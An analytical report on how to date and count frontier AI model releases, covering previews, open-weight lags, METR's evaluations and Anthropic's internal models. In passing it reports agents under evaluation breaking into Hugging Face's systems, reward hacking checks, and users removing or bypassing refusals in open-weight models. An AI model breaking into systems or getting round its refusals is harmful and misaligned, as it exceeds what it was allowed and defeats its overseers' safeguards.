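The exclusion removes most safety testers, but it leaves hard cases. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own systems, which looks like ordinary use, so the model seems to have been deployed by 7 April. Many of them had been given access several weeks before that. Deployment began with the announcement if they spent those weeks mainly evaluating the model, but earlier if they were already using it to secure their software.

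OpenAI's preview of Sol is a less clear case. The partners could use the model for real work, but OpenAI also wanted to learn whether its safeguards would interrupt legitimate users. Anyone classifying the preview would have to decide which purpose was primary.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Placing on the market | Deploy |
| Who must get access | A customer or distributor on the EU market | Any third party |
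| Does a limited preview count? | Yes, if the developer supplies it commercially in the EU | Yes, unless its main purpose is development or evaluation |
| Does free access count? | Yes, if it is part of a commercial activity | Yes |
| Does internal use count? | Usually not | No, but large developers must report on its risks separately |

Internal use is the least settled part of the European rule. A recital in the AI Act exempts a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI's engineers used it to find the cause of slow sessions in Codex, which the company sells. Whether such work is "essential" to Codex is debatable.

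Both legal definitions are closer to the first limited preview than to general availability, so a tracker that records only general availability would be a poor guide to when a developer's legal duties began.

### Matching the date to the question

For research on risk, the best release date is usually the date of first outside use. From then on, people outside the developer can misuse the model or steal access to it, and the developer can only limit what they do. The date of general availability is too late. Selected organisations had been using Mythos Preview for more than two months before the public got Fable 5.

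To study misuse by the public, an analyst should use the date when the version with its actual safeguards became generally available. Fifty vetted organisations are much less likely to misuse a model than millions of strangers are. Safeguards also affect what the public can misuse, and those on Fable 5 withhold the underlying model's strongest hacking skills.

Some risks begin even earlier, because a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's August post on pacing development cited the incident as one reason to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. Studies of what models do on their own should therefore start from first internal use, or from training itself, when those dates are available.

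General availability suits research on economic effects, since most businesses and workers can't use a model before then. Even this date tends to come before widespread use. OpenAI turned Astra off by default for Enterprise customers, so employees had to wait until an administrator enabled it. Once subscribers had access, how much they could use Astra depended on their plan. Engadget reported OpenAI's estimate that a Plus subscriber could send roughly 5 to 45 Astra messages from local applications in five hours, compared with 100 to 900 on the $200 plan.

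Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens at launch, 60% less than Mythos Preview. An economist comparing the two dates would therefore be measuring a change in price as well as a change in who could buy.

The end of training is the best date for measuring the pace of research, because later dates also reflect decisions about safety, capacity and politics. In the month before Fable 5's launch on 9 June, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards, so the launch date partly reflects how quickly they finished. The government's request also affected Sol's public date, but it did not change what OpenAI's researchers had achieved.

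Outsiders almost never know when training ended, so they need a substitute, such as the earliest date on which there is good evidence that the finished model existed. For Mythos Preview, that date is 7 April at the latest and probably some weeks earlier, since Anthropic had by then spent several weeks using the model to find software flaws. The substitute will always be late by an unknown amount, but it is closer to the end of training than the public launch is. Even the end of training is an imperfect measure of research progress, because a developer can pause training for safety reasons, as OpenAI did in 2026.

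The dates of announcements and leaks show when competitors, investors and forecasters could first react to a model. Outsiders can also use them as a starting point for estimating how long an announced model takes to be released. They are a bad choice for dating capability, because an announced model may change before release or never come out.

### Recording several dates

A tracker should store several dates for each model and state which one it uses in each count or chart. The dates of first known outside use, announcement, first limited preview and general availability cover most needs. The tracker can add first internal use and the end of training when a developer discloses them. It should record the start and end dates of any suspension separately rather than overwrite the original release date.

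Each date also needs a short note on who got access and where. "4 September, Business and higher-priced Pro plans" is much more useful than "4 September". The note lets another analyst apply a stricter definition, such as availability on a $20 plan, without researching the history again. It also helps when access spreads unevenly across platforms, as when Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services before it returned to the cloud platforms.

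A tracker should record an uncertain release date as a range. For example, the opening of Astra's API can be entered as "after 3 September, by 13 September", since entering the midpoint would make an estimate look like a known date. A tracker should also use one time zone throughout, because the same event can fall on different dates in different places. The order to suspend Fable 5 arrived on the evening of 12 June in Europe, when it was already the morning of 13 June in Japan.

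If a public list of models has room for only one release date, general availability is the best default because it is usually well documented and readers can check it. First outside use is more relevant to risk, but developers disclose it too vaguely for most lists to use it consistently.

The default must not determine which models appear, though. Access for approved customers is becoming a lasting arrangement and isn't always a step towards a public launch. In October 2026, Anthropic reorganised its programme for security professionals into three levels of access, with current Mythos models among those offered. A list that required a general availability date would leave out Mythos Preview, which scored higher than every other model on several coding tasks in Anthropic's own tests in April. The list should include such models with their preview date and leave their public date blank.

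## Open-weight models

Lists of frontier models often leave out open-weight models because closed models score higher, while they can leave out restricted-access models, such as Mythos Preview, because the public can't use them. Every model that set a record on ECI from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra was closed, so a list of record-setters from that period has no open-weight models.

### What "open" can mean

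A developer can publish several parts of a model. The weights are the trained parameters, which people need to run the model or train it further. The code may only run the model, or it may also show how the developer trained it. The training data would let outsiders check what the model learned from. The licence states what people may legally do with the parts that are published. Developers call many combinations "open", and the most common one is weights and some code without the training data.

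Licences can change between versions of the same model. In July 2024, the French developer Mistral allowed only research and non-commercial use of Mistral Large 2's weights (Willison, *Mistral Large 2*). Mistral (2025) released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use. Large 4, from October 2026, has a modified version of MIT, another standard licence.

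*Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that most companies can use Large 4 commercially, but a company that sells access to hosted models needs a separate licence from Mistral. A software company can build Large 4 into a product without one, provided that customers don't have "meaningful control over the inputs". Large 4's licence does not define how much control is meaningful. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 require a separate agreement only above $20 million in group revenue.

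A rule that admits "open models" is too vague. Epoch AI instead uses three labels: open weights with unrestricted use, with restricted use, and for non-commercial use only. The simplest inclusion rule is to admit any model whose weights anyone can download and record its licence in a separate column. An economist may then want to exclude non-commercial models, but a researcher studying misuse should keep them, because someone planning a cyberattack is unlikely to obey the licence.

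### Which frontier rules include them

Rules based on test scores, even those looser than the record rule, mostly exclude open-weight models. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on ECI. In Epoch AI's data from May, at least eleven closed models released earlier scored higher, so K2.6 would have missed even a top-10 list. The developer rule includes Kimi K3 if Moonshot counts as a leading developer.

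A compute rule includes some open-weight models, but often not the most capable ones. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes Llama 3.1-405B, Mistral Large 2 and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, all from 2024. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 22 ECI points more than the original GPT-4, but Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 5.8×10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

Large 4 could fall on either side of that threshold. Cornelißen reports that Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia chips. If the chips were as fast as H100s and ran at 40% of peak speed for 100 days, they performed about 1.3×10^25 operations. At 20% of peak speed, the total would be 6.5×10^24. The difference matters legally because the EU eases some duties for freely licensed models unless they pose systemic risk, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

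### The case for a separate list

Many questions are about the best model people can download, regardless of what closed models can do. An organisation that can't send its data to an outside company may have to choose among open-weight models. Users can also adapt these models to their own tasks and keep using a version that no provider can change.

The same freedom creates risks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. This worked for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A list of ECI records would omit GLM-5.3,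 although it is relevant to that risk.

Calling the leaders of a separate open-weight list "frontier" models can make them look stronger than they are. On 29 October 2026, the best open-weight models in Cornelißen's comparison scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59. A tracker can avoid giving the wrong impression by calling an entry an "open-weight record" and showing the best closed score beside it.

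An inclusion rule should also name the test it uses. Mistral Large 4 scored only 26 on that index, but Mistral reports that it ranked first among open-weight models on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, with 19.7%. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, scored 46%.

### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI measures the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and averages the results. For each day, it finds the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far, then the most recent date on which the overall leader was not significantly better than that model. The lag is the time since that date.

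To decide what is "significantly better", Epoch AI recalculates every ECI score on repeated random samples of its benchmark results. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an earlier leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. The average lag is four months on this test, or six months if the open-weight model's main ECI estimate has to be higher than the earlier leader's.

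Kimi K2.6 illustrates the stricter test. It scored 151.6, still below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released on 18 November 2025, so K2.6 was at least 153 days behind when it came out and at least 191 days behind by 28 May. The lag grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears, so the average lag is longer when measured daily than when measured only on release days.

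*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the independent analyst yaroslavvb (2026), measures the gap using release dates. It matches each open-weight model with the first closed model to score at least as high on the Artificial Analysis index. By this method, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026.

Epoch AI also measures the gap in points. It averaged 8 points between January and May (90% interval 7 to 11), or about seven months at the recent pace of 14 points a year. This is much closer to the stricter estimate of six months than to the headline figure of four, so the headline figure depends heavily on how generously Epoch AI treats near-ties.

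### Why the cyber estimate is longer

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months as of July 2026. AISI looked for closed models that performed about as well as the leading open-weight ones, then compared their release dates.

AISI tested GLM-5.2 in two ways. The first was a set of 70 tasks that each test a narrow skill, such as finding a software flaw, with five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The second used simulated networks in which the model had to carry out a long attack by itself. The attack on one network required 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

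AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a cybersecurity skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The upper end of the range is therefore less certain than the lower end. The range describes only the best open-weight model. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the 32-step network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and did not lead closed models in cybersecurity.

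| Test | Open-weight models compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Leaders from January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| ECI | Leaders from January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

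Subject matter probably explains much of the difference between the four-month lag Epoch AI found and AISI's four to seven months. When Epoch AI used its Cyber ECI instead of the general index in October 2026, it found a lag of six to seven months.

The choice of tests may matter too. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively for public benchmarks. AISI runs its own tasks, which should be harder to tune for. Epoch AI's estimate may also be too low because closed developers don't always release their best models.

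Epoch AI's estimate of the lag has risen slightly from three months, while AISI's has fallen from a range of 6–10 months, which it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. These trends can both be right because the estimates cover different skills and periods.

A short lag can also hide a large gap in ability. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps, so its four-month lag doesn't indicate how long open-weight models will take to reproduce them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that in a joint British and American government test, K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models.

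### Dating an open-weight release

Open-weight models need an additional date for when the weights are published, because developers may offer a model through an API first and may keep training it in between. Mistral Large 4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both changed substantially between preview and full release.

Mistral opened an API preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month. The weights it published on 29 October were for a later version of the model, trained with three more weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for completing tasks. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28% to 41%.

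A tracker should therefore have separate entries for the Large 4 preview and the final model. Using the preview date for the final model would record its score before the model had reached it and date the open-weight release 23 days too early. That error is almost a fifth of a four-month lag.

DeepSeek's use of "preview" is more confusing. DeepSeek (2026) dates the V4 preview to 24 April and the general release of V4 Pro to 13 August, 111 days later. But Epoch AI lists V4 Pro's weights as openly available from 24 April. Since anyone could download the model that day, the preview meets the usual definition of general availability.

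The August release was a different version, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813. Qazinform's *DeepSeek rolls out V4 Pro with advanced AI agents* gives DeepSeek's own scores on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, as 12.8 for the preview and 62.7 for the August version. Reuters' *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) reports that even DeepSeek's cheaper V4 Flash had beaten the preview in several independent tests.

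Merging the April and August versions of DeepSeek V4-Pro would badly distort a capability trend. According to Global Times' *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro model with stronger AI agent capabilities*, the August version scored 87.9 on Terminal-Bench, just below Claude Fable 5's 88. If an analyst assigned that score to the April date, an open-weight model would appear to have almost matched Fable 5 about 46 days before Fable 5 came out.

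The mistake is easy to make because DeepSeek kept the same model name in its API. Its August announcement mentions the app, website and API but not downloadable weights. The August version should go on an open-weight list only if DeepSeek has published its weights, and the entry should use the date they were published.

| Version | First public access | Weights available |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro preview | 24 April | 24 April |
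| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 13 August | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | 6 October | No, Mistral published a later version |
| Mistral Large 4 | 29 October | 29 October |

Epoch AI dates Kimi K3 to 16 July, but AISI was still waiting for the weights, which Moonshot had said it would release at the end of July. The 16 July date suits a list of all models but is too early for a list of open-weight models.

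### Copies that nobody can recall

When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic suspended it for everyone. A developer can't withdraw published weights this way, because people can keep their copies and pass them on. An open-weight entry may therefore need an end date for the developer's API, but not for the weights.

This permanence makes old results easier to check. DeepSeek replaced the V4 Pro preview in its API in August, but anyone who saved the April weights can still test that version. With a closed model, an outsider can repeat an old test only while the developer keeps that version available.

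Safeguards are much less durable. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, but users with the weights can often train such refusals away. Mistral plans to strengthen the safeguards, but people who run their own copies will get the stronger ones only if they install a newer version. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusal. A forecast of misuse should therefore assume that determined users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

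### Fine-tunes by other people

Anyone with the weights can also train a model further and publish the result under a new name, sometimes within days. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, and Epoch AI dates Stable Beluga 2, Stability AI's fine-tuned version, to 20 July. Stable Beluga 2 scored 116.4 on ECI, compared with 113.1 for Meta's own 70-billion-parameter chat version, although their 90% intervals overlap.

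Epoch AI lists Stable Beluga 2, a fine-tuned model, separately in its ECI data but merges such variants with their base models in its compute list. Counting every fine-tune as a release would make the release rate depend mainly on how many people upload them.

Epoch AI's selection rule for its notable-models database is a reasonable compromise. Among related versions, Epoch prefers the one that used the most compute, and it adds others that are notable in their own right. An open-weight capability list could similarly include a fine-tune only if it sets an open-weight record. The entry should name the original model and whoever fine-tuned it. A compressed copy, such as the one Mistral published alongside Large 4, belongs under the original model's entry, with its own score if someone has tested it.

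### Testing through a hosting provider

Large open-weight models are hard to run on ordinary computers. According to documentation that Cornelißen cites, the standard version of Large 4 needs eight Nvidia B300 chips. Many users and testers therefore pay a hosting provider to run the model for them.

The same weights can give different results on different hosts. A provider may compress the weights to save memory, accept only shorter inputs, or make a mistake in the software that formats requests. Epoch AI's data have separate rows for Kimi K2.5 as served by Moonshot and by Fireworks, and for GLM-4.7 as served by Z.ai and by Together, but all rows for a model share one ECI score, so that score can't be used to compare hosts.

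Testers with private tasks have fewer providers to choose from. METR needs one that runs the model correctly and reliably. It also needs zero data retention, meaning that the provider stores none of the requests, because stored tasks could leak and future models might be trained on them. *How far behind are open models* warns that poor hosting may make open-weight models look worse in private tests. This would exaggerate their lag, whereas tuning for public benchmarks makes the lag look shorter than it is.

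AISI also avoided the developers' own services, but its cost comparison uses their advertised prices. At those prices, one network test of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI cautions that real costs may differ. A tracker that records scores or costs for open-weight models should therefore name the provider and note any compression.

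As of early September 2026, METR had not added an open-weight model to its time horizon results since Kimi K2 Thinking on 19 November 2025. Hosting may be part of the reason, but it doesn't always cause a long delay, since METR published that result only 13 days after Moonshot released the model. METR's limited capacity is at least as plausible an explanation. Without newer results, its chart can't show how far behind the open-weight models of 2026 are.

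## Models the list misses

METR's shortage of open-weight results is one example of how lists of the best AI can miss models. A model may be missing because nobody has published a score for it, which anyone who can run the tests can fix. It may also be missing because its developer hasn't released it, and then only the developer can fill the gap, by releasing the model or letting outsiders see its results.

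### Public models without a score

METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate, though it may skip some releases. As of 2 September 2026, 132 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, METR had not published time horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. GPT-5.5 had scored higher on ECI than every earlier model, so the omissions included a model at the frontier.

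Those three were only examples. METR had added nothing to the chart since 8 May, so the chart included none of the twelve models in Epoch AI's September data that were released between April and August and scored above 156.

METR may have tested a model that is missing from its chart. METR's *Featured Research* lists an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol dated 26 June, the day OpenAI's preview began, yet Sol was not on the chart in early September. The chart also includes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that most people could never use. METR added it 31 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so METR apparently counts a model in limited preview as public.

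Some of the delay comes from the work of testing. METR's staff first set up access to the model, then try harnesses on a small set of practice tasks and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. The main test takes about 1,000 runs. These should finish in a day, but METR often has to restart them because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Reviewers then look for reward hacking, in which a model earns the score without doing the task as intended, and check whether the model had a large enough token budget.

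### Why the gaps are not random

Several things affect which models get a score from METR, so the missing models could bias its trend up or down. If METR picked models at random, the missing ones would only make the trend noisier.

One factor in which models get evaluated is cooperation from developers. By late October 2026, METR's list of evaluations had 15 entries about particular models. METR did 12 of them in partnership with the developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, with no company involvement. None of the 15 covered a Google or xAI model, although METR has put models from both companies on its time horizon chart.

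The strongest models are also the hardest to measure. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes, because the time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that METR's interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 13 times the lower end, so if horizons double every four months, the interval covers about 15 months of progress. METR's requirement that it be able to stand behind an estimate is therefore most likely to exclude the strongest models. Losing the highest recent points makes a trend look flatter than it is.

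Older and weaker models drop out for other reasons. When METR (2026) moved to its current task suite in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models with earlier results. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the harness, and some had been far from the frontier at release. Leaving out the weak models hardly affects a trend line fitted to the leading models, but it makes the list useless for counting releases. METR can't test the withdrawn models again on harder tasks, so their loss is more permanent.

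METR published a large update on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers judged useful.

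The longer tasks address one cause of missing scores, METR's shortage of tasks hard enough for the strongest models. Scores can still be missing because METR has limited staff or a developer doesn't cooperate. An analyst with blanks from September should look up each model by name and keep the blank if METR still has no estimate. The analyst should also record the task suite for each new score, since scores from the longer and old suites may not be comparable.

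### Reporting lag

A list can also miss a public model because nobody has entered it yet. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases to its database within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Coverage is most thorough for language and vision models developed since 2018, and probably worse for more specialised areas such as audio generation.

This lag can look like a slowdown in releases. Suppose developers release 10 notable models every month, and a database's staff add 4 of them immediately and the other 6 three months later. Someone who downloads the data at the end of June would see 10 releases a month up to March and only 4 a month from April to June. The release rate would appear to have fallen by 60%, even though it stayed constant.

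The simplest remedy is to leave out the latest months, as Kumar and Manning did with 2024. An analyst can also compare two downloads of the list made a few months apart to see how many entries were added late. The correction needed is small for a count of the best-known frontier models and larger for one that includes near-frontier models from smaller companies.

A model released only as a limited preview can go longer without a score. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI had published no official ECI score for Claude Mythos Preview, though outsiders estimated that it was on the existing trend. Anthropic can score such models itself with AECI, its in-house version of the index, which probably draws on a larger set of internal benchmarks.

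### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gave outsiders a rare look at such scores. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quotes METR's account of the data, which included benchmark scores for internal models, training compute, headcount, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

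Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

METR's main public evidence is the growth of AECI scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the figure at about 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes the difference to including newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. The table gives three other METR figures.

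| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times |
| METR, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR, with other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, but possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

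METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Its best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research, but it considers that number very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Anthropic's recent internal models under the codenames METR received. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. METR's data also include an unreleased model from 2022. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), Model 4 scored 178.6 on AECI, compared with 174.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Claude Mythos 5.1. These scores shouldn't be listed with Epoch AI's ECI scores, because Anthropic uses different benchmarks.

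The training dates give a rough idea of how far public models lagged behind internal ones. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes three internal models as better than any the public has seen. If Model 2 is one of them, Anthropic had a model by the end of July that no public model had matched by 29 October, a lag of at least 90 days. Unlike the lag for open-weight models, this lag partly reflects the ordinary work of testing a finished model and preparing it for release.

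A tracker should give Model 4 its own entry, with an empty release date, until Anthropic or METR confirms that it matches a released product. Model 4 could be the model behind both Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, four days after METR's report. But the dates alone aren't enough to confirm this, and METR says that Anthropic uses different codenames internally.

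### Why the newest models weigh so much

Adding a few models at the end of a series can change its slope a lot. For an ordinary straight-line fit,

slope = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)yᵢ ÷ Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Here tᵢ is a model's date, yᵢ is its score, and t̄ is the average date. Each score's weight is proportional to the distance between its date and t̄, so the earliest and latest models have the most influence and a model dated exactly t̄ has none.

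Suppose seven models come out two months apart, and their scores rise by 2 points a month. If the last model scores 4 points more than expected, the fitted slope rises to about 2.2 points a month, an increase of 11%. If the middle model scores 4 points more instead, the slope doesn't change. The difference between Anthropic's 1.7 and METR's 1.9 is about 12%, so a single model scoring modestly above expectations at the end of the series could produce a difference of that size.

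METR's estimate is sensitive in this way because the period since October 2025 is only a year long, and Anthropic finished all three recent internal models in the last four months of it. Errors in these models' scores therefore affect the estimate more than errors in older models' scores. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes differences between the best models harder to measure. As later models extend the series, these three will move towards the middle and affect the estimate less.

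Mixing types of date can make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't. Suppose a developer releases six models two months apart, from month 0 to month 10, with scores that rise steadily from 0 to 20. It finishes training each model two months before release. A seventh model, still internal, continues the trend with a score of 24 and will come out in month 12. If an analyst plots it in month 10, when its training ends, but plots the other six at their release dates, it appears 4 points above the trend line and raises the fitted slope by 9%. An analyst who adds internal models should therefore use the end of training for every model, or estimate when the internal ones would have come out.

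### Do public models hide an acceleration?

Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out the view that there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, though someone who looks only at public models can still argue for it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, goes further and argues that the acceleration is visible only when the internal models are included.

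Mowshowitz has a good point about the jump. A single jump raises later scores but doesn't change their slope, so it takes several later models to tell it apart from a lasting increase in pace. Models 2, 3 and 4 provide some of that evidence months before the public could have it. Wildeford's version seems too strong. Anthropic had already reported a figure of 1.7 without the newest models, and 1.7 is well inside METR's interval. Public scores can also reveal an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of one on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

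If developers always released their models three months after finishing them, the public trend would have the same slope as the internal one but lag it by three months. An acceleration in the internal trend would appear in public models about three months later. The delay would be longer only if developers started holding models back for longer or stopped releasing their best ones.

The main objection to relying on internal scores is that outsiders can't check them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, acknowledges that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. He defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. That may be a good reason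 to redact, but readers still have to take much of the argument on trust.

A developer can also influence the result through the data it provides. Rodriguez reports that METR had scores for every model Anthropic had built, so the charge that the company picked only flattering models is fairly weak. But Anthropic chose the benchmarks in AECI and decided how much of the evidence to publish. Its reporting has contained mistakes before. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative answer.

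It isn't clear whether Anthropic's incentives favor reporting a high or low speedup. A company preparing to sell shares may want to look fast, but Anthropic has also committed to stronger security and monitoring by the time AI doubles its pace of progress, which is a reason to report a speedup below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had not yet made research twice as fast. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. This supports giving outsiders access, because METR could tell readers that the public wording left out much of the uncertainty.

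Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* accepts the scores but argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. A company that starts behind can improve faster than its rivals for a while without moving the frontier any faster. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation, though METR offers two others: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

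Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the change. METR's finding on training compute doesn't rule this out, since a company can also spend more on staff and experiments. Rodriguez, however, reports that factors such as hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's 80% estimate, so outsiders can't settle this part of the dispute.

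Finally, AECI measures tasks with answers that are easy to check. Naam compares a time horizon estimated from ECI with data on real research tasks inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizon is 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's models could complete and 41 times as long as those Google's could. This gap makes it risky to assume that twice the growth in AECI means twice the growth in useful research ability, though progress on real tasks may still have accelerated.

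METR's study is good evidence that Anthropic's scores have been rising faster, but weaker evidence about why. It provides much less evidence about the rest of the industry because METR examined only one company. Applying the 1.9 figure to Google or OpenAI would be guesswork.

### Which forecasts need internal models

Forecasts about AI research have the most need to include internal models. A developer can use a model to write code and run experiments long before any customer sees it, so the public frontier is a late indicator of how much AI is speeding up research. Forecasts of accidents during testing and theft of unreleased models also need to include internal models.

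Forecasts of when a company will cross one of its own safety thresholds also depend on unreleased models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR reached that view with access to a private version of the risk report and other non-public data. A forecaster who had only public scores would have needed a wide range of possible dates, some of them already past.

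Forecasts about customers don't need to include internal models. Businesses can't buy Model 4, and the public can't misuse it unless it leaks. A snapshot of the best AI available to customers on 29 October should leave it out, because including it would overstate what customers could do. A question that resolves on a public leaderboard should likewise be scored only on public results.

The next public release is a harder case. Evidence that Anthropic had a finished model that scored 4.1 AECI points above Opus 5.5 should have led forecasters to raise the probability that a stronger Claude model would come out soon. But the developer might still release a weaker version, restrict access or cancel the launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Forecasters should therefore start from the record of past public releases and adjust for what is known about internal models. Counting Model 4 as a release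 would confuse evidence that a release may be coming with the release itself.

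## Estimating how often frontier models are released

The year ending 3 September 2026, the day GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers, shows how much the base rate of releases depends on the inclusion rule.

### One year of record-setting models

The table lists every model from that year which may have set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To qualify, a model must have scored higher than every model released on an earlier date, so two models released on the same day can both qualify. GPT-5 held the record at the start of the year, with a score of 150.00.

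Epoch AI used the July scores to study GPT-4's long lead and the September scores to estimate its latest trend. Astra came out too late to be included in either set, so its launch score comes from SentiSense's *GPT-6 Astra is cheaper than Anthropic's best, not smarter*.

| Release | Model | ECI, July edition | ECI, September edition | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.48 | 150.29 | Yes |
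| 18 November | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.43 | 153.06 | Yes |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 | 153.75 | 153.31 | Yes |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.72 | 155.07 | Yes |
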